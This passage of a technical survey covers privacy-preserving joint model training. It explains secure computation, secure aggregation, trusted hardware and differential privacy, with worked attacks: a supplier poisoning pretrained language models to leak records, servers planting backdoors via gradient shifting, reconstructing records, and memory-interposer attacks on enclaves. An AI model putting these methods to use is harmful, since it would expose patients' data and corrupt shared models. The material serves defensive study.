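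*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes two opposite attacks by whoever supplies the pretrained model that the owners start from. In models that connect pictures with text, the supplier makes the starting model as bad as possible on the target records, so that its performance on a record visibly improves if the owners train on it. In language models, the supplier makes the model memorise the targets in advance, and the owners' training then makes it forget those that aren't in their data. Correct copies of the targets can therefore help an attacker who puts them into the starting model, although they get in the way when an owner adds them to the joint training. According to the survey, records that resemble the targets also leak more, so the supplier doesn't need to know in advance exactly whose records the owners hold.

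## What secure computation protects and what it does not

An owner can follow every step of a secure protocol and still poison the shared model or search it for traces of other owners' records. This is because "secure" has a precise and fairly narrow meaning in secure multi-party computation (MPC). In his overview of the field, *Secure Multiparty Computation*, Lindell names privacy and correctness as two important requirements. Privacy means that a participant learns nothing beyond what is necessary, and correctness means that an attacker can't make the result wrong.

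Cryptographers define both requirements precisely by comparing the real protocol with an imaginary one, in which an honest helper collects every owner's records, trains the model alone, gives each owner a copy and forgets the rest. The real protocol is secure if an attacker can do no more harm in it than in the imaginary one. More exactly, for every attack on the real protocol, there must be an attack on the imaginary one that gives practically the same probabilities for what the attacker learns and what the honest owners receive.

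A secure protocol still lets an attacker choose which records to submit and study the trained model, because the attacker could do both even if a trusted helper collected the data and did the training. Many protocols also let an attacker stop the training. Helen, for example, produces no model unless all owners take part.

### What the honest helper would allow

Joint training under MPC is private and correct in the everyday sense only if the owners submit good data, no one can infer anything about the records from the finished model, and the participants behave as the protocol assumes.

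The cryptographic definition of correctness doesn't require good data. When one of five hospitals measured blood sugar in the wrong unit, the average parameter came out at 0.044 instead of 0.01. This useless result still counts as correct because an honest helper would also have calculated 0.044 from the same data.

The definition of secure computation also does not limit what the result reveals. Membership and property inference only require querying the finished model, so they work just as well on a model trained by an honest third party. In the poisoning attacks in *Truth Serum*, the attacker exploits both gaps by choosing an input that makes the output leak more.

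Designers of secure protocols generally acknowledge these limits. Zheng and colleagues say that Helen does not aim to prevent poisoning or attacks that recover training data from the finished model, and they leave the owners to decide whether to share the model. Helen does stop an owner from inventing new records in every round to suit the current model. Before training, each owner publishes encrypted summaries of its records, and at each step it proves that it is still using the same data.

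*Secure Sparse Matrix Multiplications and their Applications to Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Damie, Peter and colleagues, 2025) similarly assumes that owners supply well-formed data, and it rules out owners who forge data to make the protocol reveal private information. Its protocols handle tables that consist mostly of zeros, such as a table of which customers have watched which films. Skipping the zeros reduced the memory for one calculation from 19 terabytes to 60 gigabytes.

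However, the servers can skip the zeros only if they know how many nonzero entries each row contains, which in this example is the number of films each customer has watched. Damie and colleagues propose ways to reveal less, but argue that any efficient protocol for such data must treat some information of this kind as public. Owners should therefore check what a protocol treats as public before relying on a promise that it reveals only the result.

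### Hiding updates in a sum

Secure aggregation protects one step of federated learning, the addition of the owners' updates. Suppose three hospitals have updates of 5, 8 and 3 for some parameter, and all arithmetic keeps only the last two digits. Each pair of hospitals secretly agrees on a random number, called a mask. Hospitals 1 and 2 choose 40, hospitals 1 and 3 choose 71, and hospitals 2 and 3 choose 26. In each pair, one hospital adds the mask to its update and the other subtracts it from its own.

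| Hospital | Update | Masks | Number sent to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | + 40 + 71 | 16 |
| 2 | 8 | − 40 + 26 | 94 |
| 3 | 3 | − 71 − 26 | 6 |

The three numbers add up to 116, so the answer is 16, which is 5 + 8 + 3. Each mask is added once and subtracted once, so the masks cancel. The server learns nothing from a single number, because any update could have produced it.

In the first practical protocol, published by Bonawitz and colleagues in 2017, each pair of owners agrees only on a short random seed. Both owners then expand the seed into a mask for every parameter in the model, as *DisAgg* (2026) explains. *Federated Learning with Autotuned Communication-Efficient Secure Aggregation* (2019) puts the total communication at less than twice that of sending plain updates. Owners have to convert their updates to whole numbers before masking them.

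If an owner drops out, some masks no longer cancel. For example, if hospital 3 loses its connection before sending anything, the server gets 16 + 94 = 110, or 10 modulo 100, instead of 13, because the masks 71 and 26 remain in the sum. To prepare for this, the owners give each other secret shares of their seeds, so that enough of them can reconstruct those masks.

But hospital 3's message may only be late. If it arrives after the server has learned the paired masks, the server can add 71 and 26 to the message, 6, and read the hospital's update, 3. To prevent this, according to *LightSecAgg* (2021), each owner also adds a private mask. The other owners help the server remove the private mask if an owner's message arrived, and reveal the paired masks if that owner dropped out. They must never reveal both for the same owner.

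The 2017 protocol can finish even if a third of the devices drop out. It also protects honest owners against an attacker who controls up to a third of the devices and sees everything on the server. Its main weakness is that it pairs every device with every other, which makes 499,500 pairs for 1,000 devices. A later version, SecAgg+, pairs each device with only some of the others, so the server's workload grows much more slowly as devices join.

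With only two owners, secure aggregation can't hide their updates from each other. If hospitals 1 and 2 are the only owners and their updates sum to 13, hospital 1 can subtract its own 5 to get hospital 2's 8. No protocol can prevent this, because the sum is the result they agreed to compute. The masks still hide both updates from a server that colludes with neither hospital. Even in a group of five, one owner has recovered other owners' sentences from the average update alone.

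Masking also hides a malicious owner's update. If hospital 2 submits an update of −900 instead of 8, its masked message still looks random, so the server needs another way to check the update, such as proofs about hidden inputs.

### Does the fear of being caught keep servers honest?

The guarantee of a passively secure protocol also holds only if the participants an attacker controls are honest-but-curious, while an actively secure protocol also withstands malicious ones. Passive protocols are faster, and much of the research on secure training uses them.

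*Covert Attacks on Machine Learning Training in Passively Secure MPC* (Jagielski, Rachuri and colleagues, 2025) challenges an assumption behind a common justification for this choice, that others would notice if a company cheated. According to that justification, cheating would distort the model, others would notice when they tested its accuracy, and the company would lose its reputation.

In most of the paper, owners split their records among outside servers, one of which is malicious. The malicious server can't read the records or the model during training. It can only add an error whenever the servers multiply two secret numbers, so that x × y becomes x × y + ε. Nearly all passive protocols allow this.

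A server can change a secret-shared number without knowing its old or new value. In the first example of secret sharing, three servers held 12 as the shares 45, 81 and 86, which add up to 212, and the last two digits of the sum are the secret. If the third server adds 5 to its share, making it 91, the sum becomes 217 and the secret becomes 17.

Many multiplications in training are worth attacking, including the one that turns the model's error into a gradient. For the patient with two hospital stays and an error of 0.5, the gradient is 2 × 0.5 = 1.0. If the server adds −3, the gradient becomes −2.0 and pushes the weight in the opposite direction. Jagielski and colleagues call this attack gradient shifting.

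In gradient scaling, the server alters the error itself, which for a yes-or-no diagnosis is again p − y, the predicted probability of illness minus the true label. Suppose p is 0.2 and the server adds 5 to p. The error is then 5.2 for a healthy patient and 4.2 for an ill one, so either record pushes the model strongly towards predicting that patients are healthy. The server can also make many neurons output zero, so that a record has almost no effect on training.

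### Poisoning a model the attacker can't see

Gradient shifting is difficult because the attacker doesn't know the model's parameters. For simple linear models, Jagielski and colleagues had the attacker train a similar model on its own data, calculate how poisoned records would change that model, and add that change to the real gradients. In tests on pictures of clothing, hospital records from Texas and shopping records, the backdoor worked on at least 99.96% of test cases with the trigger. In another test, the attacker made the model misclassify five chosen cases every time. The average loss of accuracy never exceeded 2.3%.

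Neural networks require a different method, because two networks that give the same answers can have very different parameters. The attacker takes over one neuron, shifting its weights so far that it responds mainly to the trigger, and then strengthens its connection to the desired answer. On small two-layer networks, this backdoor also succeeded at very high rates, and accuracy fell by at most 4%.

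A malicious server can also help an owner who has only a few poisoned records. On the Texas records, a few mislabelled records made a linear model misclassify 8% of the attacker's targets. When the server scaled up the gradients of those records, the figure rose to 100% and accuracy stayed at 60%. With a neural network trained on shopping records, the same method raised the success rate from 36% to 90%, but accuracy fell from 54% to 41%, which made the attack easier to notice.

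### Exposing records by breaking the protocol

Gradient scaling can make an ordinary record affect the model as if it had the wrong label. Such records are easier to detect in a finished model, which is why mislabelled copies helped the attackers in the previous section. A malicious server gets a similar effect without contributing any data. The table shows the share of training records that a membership test identified at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

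| Data | Model | Without scaling | With scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital records from Texas | Linear | 3.0% | 76.0% |
| | Neural network | 0.8% | 46.6% |
| Shopping records | Linear | 1.9% | 4.5% |
| | Neural network | 0.4% | 6.0% |
| Pictures of clothing | Linear | 0.18% | 4.8% |
| | Neural network | 0.2% | 2.3% |

Accuracy fell by at most 2% on the pictures but by an average of 8% for the network trained on shopping records, a drop that careful owners might notice. The server can expose a particular person only if it also knows the order in which training uses the records. Otherwise it can make some record easier to identify but can't choose whose.

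To reconstruct a whole record, the server multiplies the record's gradient by 10,000 in the last batch of training. Because the gradient is the error times the record, it then outweighs everything the model has learned. If the record is (2, 3), the final weights are very nearly in the ratio 2 to 3. An attacker who receives the finished model can recover the record by rescaling the weights. In ten trials with pictures of clothing, the reconstructed pixels differed from the originals by an average of 1.7% of the possible range for a linear model and 3.6% for a neural network.

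This attack is impossible to miss because it reduces the model's accuracy to 10%, the same as guessing among ten classes. The abstract lists reconstruction among attacks with "essentially *zero* risk" of detection, but the paper acknowledges that reconstruction is not stealthy. Still, the owners would find out only after the attacker had the record, and they couldn't tell from the ruined model which server was responsible.

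A server that knows whose records it is handling can also make the model worse for one owner. Jagielski and colleagues simulated five parties, each with 1,000 census records from a different American state, and attacked California's. A neural network's accuracy fell from 72.4% to 65.2% for Californians, but only from 73.7% to 71.0% on average in the other states. Someone could easily mistake California's loss for the effect of a difference in its population.

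Jagielski and colleagues simulated these attacks rather than running them in a real MPC protocol. They trained small models on unencrypted numbers and inserted errors where a malicious server could have. Their simulation used ordinary decimal arithmetic, while MPC usually works with numbers rounded to a fixed precision. They expect this to make little difference, and it probably doesn't for the basic step of adding an error. But they also adjusted the strength of some attacks to the data and model, and an attacker with less suitable data might choose the wrong strength and be detected.

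The results weaken the argument from reputation most for linear models, where backdoors barely reduce accuracy. For reconstruction, the argument holds only if the risk of exposure outweighs the record's value to the attacker.

### How active security catches a false share

Actively secure protocols can detect the errors that these attacks add. SPDZ, a protocol that Helen uses for part of its computation, attaches a numerical tag to every secret number. In simplified form, the tag is the secret multiplied by a key that no single participant knows. If the secret is 12 and the key is 7, the tag is 84, and the participants hold shares of all three numbers. A server that adds 5 to the secret must also add 7 × 5 = 35 to the tag, or the two won't match. The server doesn't have the key, and real protocols use numbers so large that a guess will almost certainly fail.

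When a check fails, the honest participants stop. A malicious participant can therefore prevent the others from getting a model, but can't give them a false one without being detected. Zheng and colleagues argue that such behaviour is easy to detect in Helen and that owners can deal with it through the courts. A contract is easier to enforce when cheating leaves this kind of evidence than when a partner has only supplied unusual data.

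Running time and communication depend greatly on the protocol. *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (2026) compares passive and active protocols from the same general-purpose library on a small network for handwritten digits. The task was to verify how the network handles slightly altered inputs, not to train it. Active security raised the running time from 183 to 586 seconds and the communication from 1.26 to 10.88 terabytes. The paper's own passive protocol, designed for this task, needed only 4.3 seconds and 113 megabytes. A specialised active protocol might also be much faster than the general one, but nobody has built one for this task. Helen shows that a specialised, actively secure protocol can be practical for linear models.

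Owners might also protect only the most vulnerable steps. Jagielski and colleagues suggest using active security for the calculation that turns the model's scores into probabilities. This would stop their gradient-scaling attacks, and in one system the calculation took less than 1% of the computing time.

Gradient shifting is harder to stop, because the attacker can alter any of a huge number of multiplications. If the servers checked a random fraction a of them and the attacker altered k, the chance of missing every alteration would be

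(1 − a)^k

One of the attacks on clothing pictures altered about 1.5 million multiplications, so checking one in 50,000 would almost certainly expose it. But an attacker who altered only 15,000 would escape about 74% of the time. Jagielski and colleagues also don't know how to build such a spot check without losing its efficiency or letting the attacker know in advance which multiplications the servers will check.

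### What encrypted training costs today

Small models can now train under MPC in less than an hour. *Privacy-Preserving Detection of Rare Disease-Associated Cell Subsets via Secure Multi-Party Computation* (2026) describes a network for detecting rare cells linked to a disease. Three servers made 20 passes over the training data in about 20 minutes on a 5 gigabit-per-second connection, and in about 45 minutes at 1 gigabit per second. The hospitals could go offline after sending their secret shares of the data. In a related test on leukaemia, the secure version's estimates of the proportion of diseased cells were off by 1.0 percentage point on average, compared with 0.8 for a standard version without encryption.

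Federated learning can instead use homomorphic encryption, which lets a server add encrypted numbers without decrypting them. *Towards End-to-End Privacy-Preserving AI for Real-Time ECG Monitoring* (Yüksel, 2026) reports how much overhead this added to training on 21,799 heart recordings for different ways of dividing the data among simulated hospitals.

| Division of the data | Added cost | Accuracy |
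|---|---|---|
| Different patients at each hospital | 30% | 97.8% |
| Different fields about the same patients | 456% | 99.9% |
| Both, with a separate server | 58% | 98.2% |
| Both, with one owner also acting as the server | 1,200% | 97.1% |

A 456% increase in training time turns one hour into more than five and a half, and a 1,200% increase turns it into 13. The increase is smallest when hospitals hold different patients, since the server then mainly adds up updates. These figures come from *Federated learning with homomorphic encryption for secure real time ECG anomaly detection* (2026), a journal article whose abstract gives a range of only 30% to 456%, omitting the slowest arrangement. All the tests assume honest-but-curious participants. The accuracies are hard to interpret because a model trained on the pooled data reached only 98.5%, less than one of the encrypted versions.

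Measurements outside a simulation can also mislead. Sharma, Pajula and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning via Differential Privacy and Homomorphic Encryption*, trained a model of heart disease risk on Swedish health records, using machines at separate organisations connected over the internet. A tiny neural network with 66 parameters took 37,771 seconds to train without encryption and 63,713 seconds with it, about seven hours longer.

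Very little of that time went into encryption. Encrypting and decrypting an update took 0.02 seconds, or five seconds over 250 rounds. A version that added noise instead of encrypting took 62,721 seconds, nearly as long as the encrypted version. Part of the delay may come from larger messages, since an encrypted update took up 5.4 megabytes, but some may also come from differences between runs on shared cloud machines. With an even smaller model, the encrypted version was slightly faster than the plain one. Encryption didn't noticeably affect the accuracy of either model.

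The protection also depends on who holds the decryption key. In the Swedish system, the server couldn't read the updates, but the owners could decrypt the combined result. If all owners have the same key, any of them could read another's update by intercepting it or getting it from the server. Helen avoids this by splitting the key so that nobody can decrypt anything unless every owner cooperates.

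### Protected hardware

A trusted execution environment is a part of a processor that keeps its memory encrypted and hides its work from the rest of the computer. Owners send it their encrypted records, and it decrypts them, trains the model and releases only the result. This is usually much faster than MPC or homomorphic encryption, because the processor computes directly on the decrypted records. The training program can also search the records for duplicates or combine the updates with a robust aggregation rule, without showing the records or updates to anyone.

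Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) explains that secure enclaves separate who runs a chip from who secures it and who controls the data. A cloud company can run the machine without seeing the records, but the data owners have to trust the chip's maker. Before sending any data, the owners request an attestation from the chip, which is a signed statement of which program it has loaded. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to AMD's version, notes that an attestation doesn't show the program is correct, so a training program with a flaw that leaks records would pass the check.

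In 2025, researchers showed that someone with access to the machine can break this protection cheaply by placing a small device, called an interposer, between a memory module and its slot. Intel (2025) describes two such attacks on its processors. In WireTap, the device only reads the encrypted memory, while in Battering RAM it redirects memory addresses so that the attacker can read and change protected data. The Battering RAM device cost less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven, whose researchers helped develop it.

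Both attacks worked on an older type of memory. In October 2025, a third attack, *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), extended the method to the newer DDR5 memory. The equipment cost under $1,000, although earlier work had put the cost of such a set-up at around $170,000. The attacker also has to control the machine's operating system.

These attacks work because the processors always encrypt the same data at the same address to the same value, as long as the key stays the same. If a program writes each patient's diagnosis, ill or healthy, to the same address in turn, an observer sees only two encrypted values, and knowing one patient's diagnosis is enough to decode all the others. Chuang and colleagues used repeated values in a similar way to extract the key with which an Intel processor signs its attestations. With that key, they could sign statements that a program was running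 under protection when it wasn't. They also passed off an attestation from an NVIDIA graphics processor in another computer as their own.

No software update will fix this on current chips. Intel told the researchers that an update can't change the memory encryption, and it says in *TEE.fail* (2025) that its technology is still not meant to withstand such physical attacks. AMD takes the same position in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and announces no countermeasures.

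A consortium is safer if it rents a machine from a cloud company than if one member hosts it. *TEE Anchor* (2026) points out that a guarded data centre makes it harder to install an interposer, and some services now check where a chip is before trusting it. But physical security may not be enough, since *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) presents a software-only attack that extracts a root secret from one generation of AMD's server processors.

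Protected hardware is even less reliable when each owner trains on its own premises. A consortium might use it there to prevent owners from tampering with the training software, so that every update comes from training on data. But an owner has the time and physical access to attach an interposer to its own server. If it steals the attestation key this way, it could forge an update and attach a valid signature to pass it off as the approved program's output.

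## Differential privacy as a limit on leakage and on influence

Secure computation and protected hardware hide the records during training, but they don't limit what the finished model reveals. Differential privacy limits that by adding random noise during training, so that the model would come out almost the same if any one record were left out or changed. Nobody can then learn much about a single record from the model. Differential privacy also limits poisoning, because altering one record can't change the model much.

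### The definition

An old survey method called randomised response shows how noise can protect people. A hospital asks patients whether they smoke, and each patient gives the true answer with a probability of 75% and the false one otherwise. A "yes" is then only three times as likely from a smoker as from a non-smoker, so a single answer is weak evidence. The hospital can still estimate the share of smokers, s. If 45% of a large group say yes, then 0.75 × s + 0.25 × (1 − s) = 0.45, so s is 40%.

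Differential privacy sets a limit of this kind on any calculation. A training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible models,

P[M(D) is in S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) is in S] + δ

The probabilities come from the random choices made during training. One record can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, so a smaller ε (epsilon) means stronger protection. In the survey, this maximum factor is 3, which makes ε about 1.1. The factor is 1.1 at ε = 0.1, 2.7 at ε = 1 and almost 3,000 at ε = 8.

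The number δ (delta) allows a small extra probability beyond the limit set by ε. It should be far below one divided by the number of records, because a method that published one random record out of 10,000 would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 1/10,000.

### Private gradient descent

Abadi and colleagues adapted ordinary training to meet this definition in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016). *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) gives the formulas for each training step:

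1. Draw a random batch of records and calculate the gradient g of each record separately.
2. Shrink every gradient longer than a limit C to length C, by multiplying it by min(1, C / ‖g‖).
3. Add up the gradients, then add bell-shaped random noise with a standard deviation of σ × C to every parameter's total.
4. Divide by the number of records in the batch and adjust the model as usual.

Suppose C is 1 and two records have the gradients (3, 4) and (0.3, 0.4). The first has length 5, so clipping shrinks it to (0.6, 0.8). The second has length 0.5, so it stays the same. The sum is (0.9, 1.2), and if σ is 1, the noise is about as large as the sum and obscures it. With 1,000 records, half of each kind, the sum would be (450, 600), and the same noise would hardly change it. Private training therefore works much better with many records.

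Private training has to limit the size of each record's gradient before adding the gradients together, because a limit on their average doesn't limit how much one record contributes to it. Engineers often limit gradients for other reasons too, and in those cases they can limit the average for the whole batch instead. According to *How to DP-fy ML* (2023), computing a separate gradient for each record is the slowest part of private training.

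Each training step uses the data again, so the privacy loss accumulates. The simplest accounting method adds up the ε of every step, so 1,000 steps at 0.01 each total 10. More precise methods give much lower guaranteed limits for the same training. *That which we call private* (Erlingsson, Mironov and colleagues, 2019) compared methods on a simple classifier of shopping records. With the same noise and a δ of 0.00001, simple addition gave an ε of 8,421 and a newer method gave 10, although the model leaked exactly as much in both cases. Two values of ε are therefore comparable only if they were calculated with equally precise methods.

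The privacy guarantee also depends on the software correctly implementing the algorithm analyzed in the proof. *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026) found that several existing implementations, including PrivImage and DP-FETA, give noticeably weaker guarantees than claimed.

### What epsilon means for membership inference

Suppose an attacker declares that a patient was in the training data whenever the model falls into some set S. If her record was in the data, the probability of this is the attack's true-positive rate. If it wasn't, the probability is the false-positive rate. The definition then says directly that

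true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ

The table shows what this allows when δ is negligible. The last column gives the highest possible share of correct guesses on an even mix of members and non-members, which is 1 / (1 + e^(−ε)).

| ε | Members found at a false-positive rate of 0.1% | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | at most 0.11% | at most 52.5% |
| 1 | at most 0.27% | at most 73.1% |
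| 5 | at most 14.8% | at most 99.3% |
| 8 | no limit | at most 99.97% |

At ε = 8 the formula gives a limit of 298%, which rules out nothing because it is above 100%. *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy* (2013) shows that the definition also sets a minimum share of members that an attack must miss, but at ε = 8 that minimum is only about one in 3,000.

At ε = 1, no attack can identify more than 0.27% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Without differential privacy, Tramèr and colleagues identified 59% at the same rate by adding mislabelled copies to the training data.

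This limit holds even if the attacker wrote every other record in the dataset, because the definition covers any two datasets that differ in one record, whatever the other records contain. Mislabelled copies can still give the target's real record a large gradient, but private training shrinks that gradient to length C and adds enough noise to hide a gradient of that length.

### Why attacks often find less than the limit allows

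Attacks on privately trained models usually do much worse than the formula permits. In the test on shopping records with a guaranteed ε of 10, a simple attack found 7.8% of members at a false-positive rate of 5%. Working backwards from these rates gives a measure of leakage, because the formula implies that the true ε must be at least ln(7.8 / 5), or about 0.44. (Erlingsson and colleagues used a looser conversion and reported 0.04.) *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar test that measured an ε of about 0.09 for a language model with about a billion parameters, trained at ε = 5.

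Such measurements give only a lower bound on the true ε, which a better attack might raise. But the guarantee assumes an attacker who already knows every record except one, as Lowy, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large Epsilon Defend Against Practical Membership Inference*. They studied an attacker who knows only that the data are a random half of some larger group, such as a hospital's patients. For one private method and some groups, a guaranteed ε of 7.5 limited this attacker as strictly as an ε of 0.1, allowing it to guess right at most 52.5% of the time. The extra protection was smaller in groups with unusual members, who are easier to recognise.

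A method can also meet Lowy and colleagues' weaker definition without being differentially private. They prove that their attacker guesses right at most two times in three against one method that isn't ε-differentially private for any finite ε.

These arguments are less reassuring in joint training, because a dishonest owner knows part of the data exactly, and colluding owners know more. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (2025), the standard analysis also assumes an attacker who sees the model after every training step. That assumption is unrealistic for an attacker who can only query a finished model, but in federated learning every owner receives the shared model in each round.

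An attacker with enough power can come close to the guaranteed limit on leakage. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026) reports that testers who could freely choose a record's gradient measured an ε within 30% of the guaranteed value. Tramèr and colleagues warn that tests with ordinary records may underestimate leakage when someone poisons the data. A low measured ε is therefore a poor reason for competitors to accept a high guaranteed ε.

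### Protecting one record or a whole owner

The definition compares datasets that differ in one record, but it also applies to datasets that differ in one owner. *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual way to protect whole owners. In each round, the server limits every owner's update to a maximum length, sums them, adds noise and takes the average. This is private gradient descent with updates in place of single gradients.

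A guarantee for single records says little about a whole hospital. If two datasets differ in k records, the group rule replaces ε with kε. For a hospital with 1,000 records, ε = 1 per record becomes ε = 1,000, and e^1,000 is a number with 435 digits, so nothing protects the hospital as a whole. The rule also multiplies δ by

(e^(kε) − 1) / (e^ε − 1)

For only ten records at ε = 1, this turns a δ of 0.00001 into about 0.13.

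Property inference can succeed despite record-level differential privacy, because the guarantee weakens as more records change. Raising the share of women among a hospital's 2,000 patients from 33% to 67% changes 680 records, far too many for the guarantee to hide. The guarantee is also weaker for a patient with several records. If a hospital stores five visits as five records, the patient's ε is five times the record-level ε, and a duplicate at a second hospital raises it further.

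Protecting all of an owner's data is practical with very many phones, but with five hospitals the noise can overwhelm the updates. Suppose a model has a million parameters and the server limits each update to length 1. An update spread evenly across the parameters changes each one by 0.001. If the sum of the updates contains noise of standard deviation 1 per parameter, the average over five hospitals contains noise of 0.2 per parameter, which is 200 times the change itself. With 10,000 phones, the noise is 0.0001, a tenth of the change.

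Phones have another advantage because each one takes part in few rounds. Selecting them at random lowers ε without extra noise, at least against attackers who can't tell which devices the server picked. Xie and colleagues calculated ε for record-level privacy when the server picks ten of 30 owners per round. Accounting for this selection lowered ε after 200 rounds from 2.70 to 0.87. Five hospitals that all take part in every round don't get this reduction.

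When there are only a few data owners, no differentially private algorithm can fully avoid making the model less useful. Suppose that training on meaningless data produces a useful model once in 1,000 attempts. Replacing the meaningless data of all five hospitals with real data can multiply that probability by at most e^(5ε). With ε = 1 per hospital and a negligible δ, the hospitals would get a useful model at most 14.8% of the time. With a million phones, the factor is e^1,000,000, so this bound doesn't rule out a useful model.

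Xie and colleagues consider record-level privacy more suitable when a few institutions train a model together, while systems with many devices commonly protect each owner's data as a whole. In a hospital consortium, patients can therefore get a meaningful guarantee, but the hospitals usually can't.

Even owner-level privacy doesn't hide facts about the population. A keyboard model can learn phrases that millions of people use without revealing which phrases one person types.

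### A limit on poisoning

The same inequality limits what an attacker can achieve with bad records. If some outcome has probability p without an attack, then after an attacker changes k records its probability is at most

e^(kε) × p + δ × (e^(kε) − 1) / (e^ε − 1)

Suppose a model approves a certain fraudulent payment in 0.1% of training runs, and ε is 0.1. Ignoring δ, an attacker who changes ten records can raise this rate to at most 0.27%. The limit rises to 14.8% for 50 records and exceeds 100% for 70, where it no longer constrains the attacker. A δ of one in a million adds about 0.14 percentage points to the limit for 50 records. At ε = 1, the limit exceeds 100% with only seven records.

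In *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019) prove a limit on how much an attacker can reduce the average gap between the model and what the attacker wants. If δ is zero, changing k records can't reduce this gap below e^(−kε) times its original value. To cut it to a tenth, the attacker must change at least 24 records at ε = 0.1, but only three at ε = 1. If δ isn't zero, the theorem doesn't rule out closing the gap completely by changing a finite number of records.

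Ma and colleagues also attacked simple private models. One model predicted the quality of 1,598 wines at ε = 1, and the attacker wanted it to give one of the worst a high score. Changing 100 records, about 6% of the data, brought the model considerably closer to that goal. Another model was trained at ε = 0.1 on the records of 310 orthopaedic patients to recognise abnormal spines. The attacker changed some of these records and pushed the model towards classifying a cluster of ten abnormal cases as normal.

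The theorem guaranteed almost no protection in the wine example, because its bound allowed the attacker to reduce the cost by a factor of e^100. The actual attacks fell well short of their theoretical limits in all the experiments. Either stronger attacks exist, or private training resists poisoning better than the theorem guarantees, because the theorem does not account for how a particular model learns.

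A dishonest hospital may control thousands of records, so a consortium can't rely on the record-level limit. Xie and colleagues studied the owner-level version. Let A be the average probability that the model gives its preferred answer, B the average probability of the next most likely one, and d = δ / (e^ε − 1). They prove that the preferred answer stays the same as long as the number of dishonest owners is below

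ln((A + d) / (B + d)) / (2ε)

Each average is over many models trained with different random noise. With ε = 0.63, δ = 0.0029, A = 95% and B = 5%, the formula gives 2.3, so two dishonest owners can't change the answer. Even if the model were completely certain, the formula would give only 4.5.

That matches the experiment, in which 200 simulated owners trained a network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. At ε = 0.63, the network was 97% accurate, and Xie and colleagues could guarantee that some of its answers would stay the same even if about four owners were dishonest. The guarantee covers every possible attack, including forged updates. Enlarging the forged updates 50 or 100 times made little difference in the tests, because the server shrank them again.

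More privacy didn't always make the answers more secure. A lower ε reduces each owner's influence, but the extra noise also makes the model less certain, and A and B move closer together. On photographs of aeroplanes and birds, the best ε was about 0.15. The method could also withstand fewer dishonest owners when the owners' data differed more.

Obtaining the guarantee greatly weakens privacy. Xie and colleagues averaged 1,000 models, each trained on the same owners' data with an ε of 0.63. By simple addition, the total ε is 630, so the owners can't publish the averaged answers and still claim an ε of 0.63. The δ is also large for 200 owners, since a method that published a random owner's entire data in 58% of runs would satisfy it.

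In a second experiment, ten owners trained with record-level privacy, a setup closer to a hospital consortium. At an ε of about 0.4, the method could withstand about 12 poisoned records in total, compared with about five entire owners under owner-level privacy at a similar ε. The method assumed that dishonest owners would train on bad data but still run the prescribed training software, including the step that adds noise.

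### Who adds the noise

The noise can come from the server, from each owner separately or from all owners together. Suppose 100 owners each send an update of length at most 1, and noise with a standard deviation of 1 is enough to hide any one update.

| Who adds noise | Noise in the sum | What the owners rely on |
|---|---|---|
| The server, once | 1 | The server, which sees every update |
| Each owner, enough to hide its own update | 10 | Their own software |
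| Each owner, a tenth as much, under secure aggregation | 1 | The protocol, and the other owners adding their share |

Independent noise partly cancels out, so if 100 owners each add noise of 1, the sum has noise of 10 rather than 100. With a million phones, the total noise would still be 1,000 times as large as necessary. Large networks have therefore mostly relied on a server to add the noise, although this doesn't protect the updates from the server itself. Xie and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own owner-level method. Noise that an owner adds before sending an update also makes gradient inversion harder.

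Secure aggregation allows the owners to split the noise among themselves. Each adds noise of only 0.1, which wouldn't hide its update alone, but the server sees only the sum, which contains the full amount. However, if five hospitals each add noise of 0.45 to reach a total of 1, four colluding hospitals can subtract their own noise and updates from the sum. The fifth hospital's update then has less than half the intended protection, so each hospital would have to add more noise. Under MPC, the participants can instead generate the noise jointly without anyone learning it.

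For record-level privacy among a few hospitals, the simplest arrangement is often for each hospital to run private gradient descent itself. Patients already trust the hospital with their records, and five hospitals adding noise separately produce only √5, or about 2.2, times as much noise as a single trusted server would. If a patient's record is at only one hospital, its protection depends on that hospital's noise, and Xie and colleagues prove that the ε for the whole system is the largest ε at any hospital, not the sum.

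Having each hospital add its own noise protects honest hospitals' patients even if another hospital skips this step, but it doesn't limit what that hospital can do to the model. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Your Privacy My Cloak* that noise added by each owner doesn't reliably stop backdoors, because a malicious owner can ignore the rules for adding it.

### Values in use and their cost in accuracy

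The American standards agency NIST regards an ε of at most 1 as strong protection, according to *Differential Privacy in Federated Learning* (2025). That study applied randomised response to federated training on hypertension data. As ε fell, the model became less accurate, especially for people without hypertension. Overall accuracy can therefore understate the loss for one group.

Strong guarantees have greatly reduced accuracy on harder tasks. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* cites a 2021 result in which the best accuracy at an ε of about 1 was 60%, against more than 99% for the best methods without privacy. A common remedy is to start from a model trained on public data, as Xie and colleagues did for photographs, so that the model has less to learn from the private records. Having more private records also helps, because the noise in each step stays the same while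 the sum it is added to grows.

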